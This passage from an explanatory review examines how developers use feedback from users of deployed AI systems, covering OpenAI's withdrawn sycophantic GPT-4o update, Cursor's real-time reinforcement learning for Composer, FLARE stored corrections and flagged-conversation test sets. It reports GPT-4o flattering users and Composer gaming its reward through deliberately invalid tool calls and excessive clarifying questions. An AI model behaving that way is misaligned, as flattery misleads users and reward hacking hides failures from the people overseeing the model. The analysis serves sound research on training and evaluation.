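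Xie and colleagues come closest, because their evaluator model, FenCE, was trained on human judgements and then labelled far more text than people could. When FenCE replaced a Llama model that had not been trained as a judge in Tian and colleagues' method, precision on biographies rose from 58.5% to 60.9%. FenCE also drew on more sources of evidence, so human judgements may explain only part of that difference.

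## Records of deployed systems

Companies can use feedback from customers of their deployed products in three main ways. They can turn it into a reward, so that training favours the answers users like. They can use complaints to find likely errors and have experts label them. They can also save the conversations that drew complaints and test later models on them. A mistaken complaint does the most harm when it is used as a reward, because the model learns from it directly. An expert reviewing it loses a few minutes, and saving it for testing only adds a question that the older model answered correctly.

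### Stars and thumbs as a reward

The 148,000 star ratings of translated product titles mentioned earlier, which proved too unreliable to train on, came from eBay. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer and colleagues had more success training a now-obsolete type of translation system on implicit feedback from people who searched the site in another language. Shoppers have little reason to rate a title carefully, but they do want to find the right product.

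In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed ChatGPT's memory and used newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

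An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If a developer adds one new signal with 25% of the total weight, the honest answer still scores 0.075 higher overall (0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3). If the developer adds both, with a combined weight of 50%, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher. A developer who tested each new signal separately would not find the problem.

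OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it. The standard evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because the thumbs ratings were used in both the training and the A/B test, a model that had learned to attract approval would do well in both.

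The release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI measured hallucinations, but mainly to track progress, not to block a release. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The release finished on a Friday, and the sycophancy was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

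OpenAI then decided that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a release even if the A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, promised to give more weight to expert testers, and planned an opt-in trial phase for users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when users later discover that they received bad advice. It would help less with a false claim about Marie Curie's prizes, because a reader who never discovers the error will stay satisfied.

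The episode is consistent with the studies in which raters favoured agreement, but it does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Neither of OpenAI's statements compares the update with an otherwise identical version trained without those ratings. OpenAI also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The statements do not give the model's factual precision before and after the update.

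Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, from January 2026, examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model could weaken a user's autonomy by distorting their beliefs, replacing their own value judgements or leading them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. Ratings dropped when users appeared to have acted on the model's words or judgements in ways they regretted. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs continued to rate the conversations well, so ratings can miss harm that the user hasn't discovered.

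Users choose whether to rate conversations, and the comparison is correlational. People who discuss relationships or personal crises may rate differently from people who want help with a spreadsheet, whatever the model tells them. Still, a developer who used these ratings as a reward without correcting for this pattern would risk favouring the harmful conversations.

### User responses as a reward for a coding model

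Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its model Composer on the behaviour of the programmers who use it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor releases a version of the model, and the editor records how users respond to its work.
2. The company converts these responses into rewards, using billions of tokens from real sessions.
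3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model.
4. The new version takes a set of coding tests, and Cursor releases it if they show no significant decline.

Cursor's main alternative is to train in simulated coding environments. A simulation can reproduce the computer fairly well, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. Because the cycle is short, the feedback is also about almost the same model as the one being trained. According to Jackson and colleagues, older feedback would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh feedback is noisy enough to require large batches.

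In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. If these are relative changes, 100 dissatisfied messages would fall to about 97. Jackson and colleagues report neither the number of users nor a margin of error. The first two measures closely resemble the user responses that supplied the reward, so they are stronger evidence that training achieved its immediate aim than that the code was better.

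Composer also found two ways to exploit the reward. One involved tool calls, which the model often has to make, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at the task. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success. An attempt with valid calls earns −0.4 on average, while a discarded example earns 0. Cursor solved the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

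The other exploit was harder to spot because it involved asking clarifying questions, which a good assistant should do when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, and nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too many. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

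Similarly, a chatbot that replied to every question about Curie by asking what the user meant would make no false claims but provide no information. As with abstention, the developer also has to track how often the model attempts the task.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to go unnoticed with real users, because people with work to do will complain, and each exploit then serves as a bug report. They write that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward truly captures what users want. The GPT-4o update shows that this condition is hard to meet, since the people in the A/B test liked a model that OpenAI later withdrew. Cursor also caught the drop in edits only because it was measuring how often the model edited.

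Coding is a favourable case for this kind of training because a programmer can run the code and will probably soon discard an edit that breaks something. A false date in a biography written by a chatbot causes no error message. Users may also keep code with a hidden bug, especially since Cursor currently receives its feedback within an hour of the edit, which leaves little time to find one. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. They did not measure whether factual claims were true, so the gains they report are not evidence of better factual precision.

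### Complaints as a way to find errors

OpenAI used complaints more cautiously for GPT-4, a 2023 model it has since replaced. According to its GPT-4 report, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual, gathered new labels for them and used those labels to train reward models. The complaints selected cases for labellers, who then decided which answers were better, so a false complaint did not automatically become a false training target.

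The hypothetical raters described earlier illustrate why this division of labour is useful. When 95% of a model's claims are true, an expert would find about 39 errors in 100 claims that these raters reject, compared with about five in 100 claims chosen at random. The expert would also keep the raters' 61 or so mistaken rejections out of the training data.

The method cannot find errors that users miss. In this example, users do not complain about 40% of the false claims. A developer should therefore have experts check a random sample of claims too. That sample would also show how many errors users fail to report, which cannot be worked out from the complaints alone.

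GPT-4 made fewer factual errors than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, but the two models differed in far more than the relabelled answers, so the results do not show how much those answers contributed. Iyer and colleagues' experiment, in which a hired worker corrected the queries that users rejected, has the same limitation.

### Corrections stored as facts

A developer can also use corrections without training the model. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2025) describes FLARE, a system built at Intel. FLARE extends retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt before the model answers.

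FLARE keeps a second collection, built from users' comments. A language model first combines each comment with the conversation around it. For example, the reply "Wrong, it is Donald Trump" to an answer about the US president is stored as a complete sentence that names the office and the year. The model then separates factual corrections from advice about style, and GPT-4o merges entries that repeat or contradict each other. When someone later asks a similar enough question, FLARE adds the stored facts to the prompt and the style advice to the model's instructions.

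Pelc and colleagues tested this on 30 questions about events in 2024 and 2025, too recent for GPT-4o to have learned about in training. Human evaluators had already commented on the system's answers to 70 related questions. With those comments available, the average score from an AI judge rose from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5. For example, the system had named Mikey Madison as the first American of Dominican descent to win an acting Oscar, but with the stored correction it correctly named Zoe Saldaña.

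Both scores come from the same system, one with the comments and one without, so the comments probably caused the improvement. But the researchers derived the test questions from examples that already had feedback. The result shows that the system can reuse an answer someone has given it, and is only weak evidence of how it handles questions nobody has commented on.

The researchers also tested FLARE with feedback from a deployed system that answers technical questions about wireless networking. Over a year, users who had clicked "dislike" left 210 written comments. The researchers rephrased 80 of the original questions and checked whether FLARE could find and use the relevant comments. It found them for 76 questions, or 95%, but used the feedback in only 61% of its answers. In one case, a user had explained that a manufacturer used two versions of a product but not a third. FLARE retrieved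 the comment but still listed all three.

The 61% also measures whether an answer followed the feedback, not whether it was correct. FLARE gives every retrieved comment equal weight, regardless of who wrote it or when, and never checks a correction against an independent source. If a user wrongly wrote that Curie's 1911 prize was in Physics, FLARE could store that as a fact and supply it to the next person who asked. Anyone who can submit feedback can also submit false corrections on purpose, which is a risk for every system that learns from its users.

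Pelc and colleagues plan to weight comments by relevance, age and the author's credibility. Storing each correction with its evidence would also help, because a reviewer could check the correction before the system used it. A developer can at least delete a bad entry, as with Cook and colleagues' memory of database questions.

### Flagged conversations as a test set

OpenAI now also measures progress with a test made from ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, with identifying details removed (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). New models respond to the same conversations, and a language model with web access checks their responses for errors. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually likely to produce hallucinations and do not represent ordinary use.

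In May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's new default model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on these conversations than GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI published similar comparisons in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), from March, and in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which covers the two models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. The last column of the table gives results on difficult prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance.

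| New model | Compared with | Reduction in errors, flagged conversations | Reduction in errors, high-stakes prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, with web search | Earlier models | 22.5% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, without web search | Earlier models | 9.6% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 30% | Over 60% |
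| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 60% | About 60% |

OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) gives two further figures for the share of answers with at least one error on financial, medical and legal prompts, 62% for Luna and 68% for Sol. These figures were not measured on the conversations that users flagged.

Users' complaints supplied the test questions, so the 37.3% gain could have come from any improvement in the model, not only from training on complaints. OpenAI does not attribute the gain to such training. GPT-5.5 Instant was more capable in general, and OpenAI mentions that it had become better at deciding when to search the web. Search matters on this test, since GPT-5.3 Instant's improvement was more than twice as large with web access as without it. GPT-5.5 Instant also improved more on the high-stakes prompts than on the flagged conversations,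 which would be surprising if training on complaints had been the main cause.

The way OpenAI chose the conversations can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each get 10% of all questions wrong, and their errors are independent. On a test made only from the older model's errors, that model would have an error rate of 100% and the newer one 10%. The newer model would appear to make 90% fewer errors, although the two are equally accurate. The real effect must be much smaller, because models share many weaknesses and do not always repeat their own mistakes. It also depends on how many of the flagged answers came from the model used for comparison or a closely related model.

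In the July 2026 system card for the original GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI gave flagged conversations two scores: whether an answer contained any factual error, and whether it repeated the error the user had reported. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors slightly less often than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often. Training on users' complaints could produce this pattern, but so could a new model that simply makes different mistakes. Reporting both scores is useful because the first also counts any new errors that replaced the old ones.

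The percentages do not give factual precision either. A 37.3% reduction could mean that the share of false claims fell from 10% to 6.3%, or from 2% to 1.3%. If it refers to the number of false claims per answer, shorter answers could account for much of it. For example, if answers went from 20 claims with 10% false to 14 claims with 9% false, the average number of false claims per answer would fall from 2 to 1.26, a 37% reduction, but precision would rise by only one percentage point. OpenAI did advertise GPT-5.5 Instant's answers as more concise. However, the system card describes the measure as the percentage of claims with an error, which would rule out this explanation if the announcement uses the same measure.

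An automated grader with web access can reject many true claims, as Amatya and colleagues found with VeriScore. A different grader might do much better, but a model could still lower its measured error rate by choosing claims that are easier to confirm online.

The test is still useful because it contains subjects that real people asked about and mistakes that at least one person noticed, which a benchmark written by researchers may not. It is most informative if the developer keeps the conversations out of training, since a model that has learned the corrections could pass without becoming more accurate elsewhere.

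### What a control group would add

A company cannot tell from a fall in complaints alone whether an update has made its model more accurate. If 10% of answers contain an error, and users notice half of these errors and report a fifth of the ones they notice, they will complain about errors in 1% of answers. If the next version is equally accurate but writes more persuasively, so that users notice only 30% of the errors, the complaint rate drops by 40%, to 0.6%.

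Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, a news report on GPT-5.5 Instant, points out that users may trust a model more as its error rate falls, even though it still makes mistakes. They might then check its answers less and report a smaller share of the remaining errors. The mix of users and questions and the placement of the feedback buttons also change over time.

An A/B test removes some of these problems by assigning users to the old or new version at random during the same period. Changes in the season or the user base then affect both groups equally. But the test detects only differences in what it measures. OpenAI's test in April 2025 had a comparison group and was still misleading, because it measured whether people liked the answers. An A/B test of a complete update also cannot show which changes in the update mattered.

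To isolate the effect of user feedback on factual precision, a developer would train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training includes the feedback. Each user would receive one copy at random, and experts would check a random sample of each copy's answers without knowing which copy produced them. The experts would also count claims and abstentions, in case one copy had become more precise by making fewer claims.

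The checking need not be expensive. If errors were independent, the experts would need about 3,200 claims from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in false claims from 10% to 8%. At 30 claims per answer and the $4 that Min and colleagues paid to check a biography, checking both samples would cost less than $1,000. Errors tend to cluster in the same answers, so a real study might need several times as many claims, but training the second copy would probably still cost far more than checking its answers.
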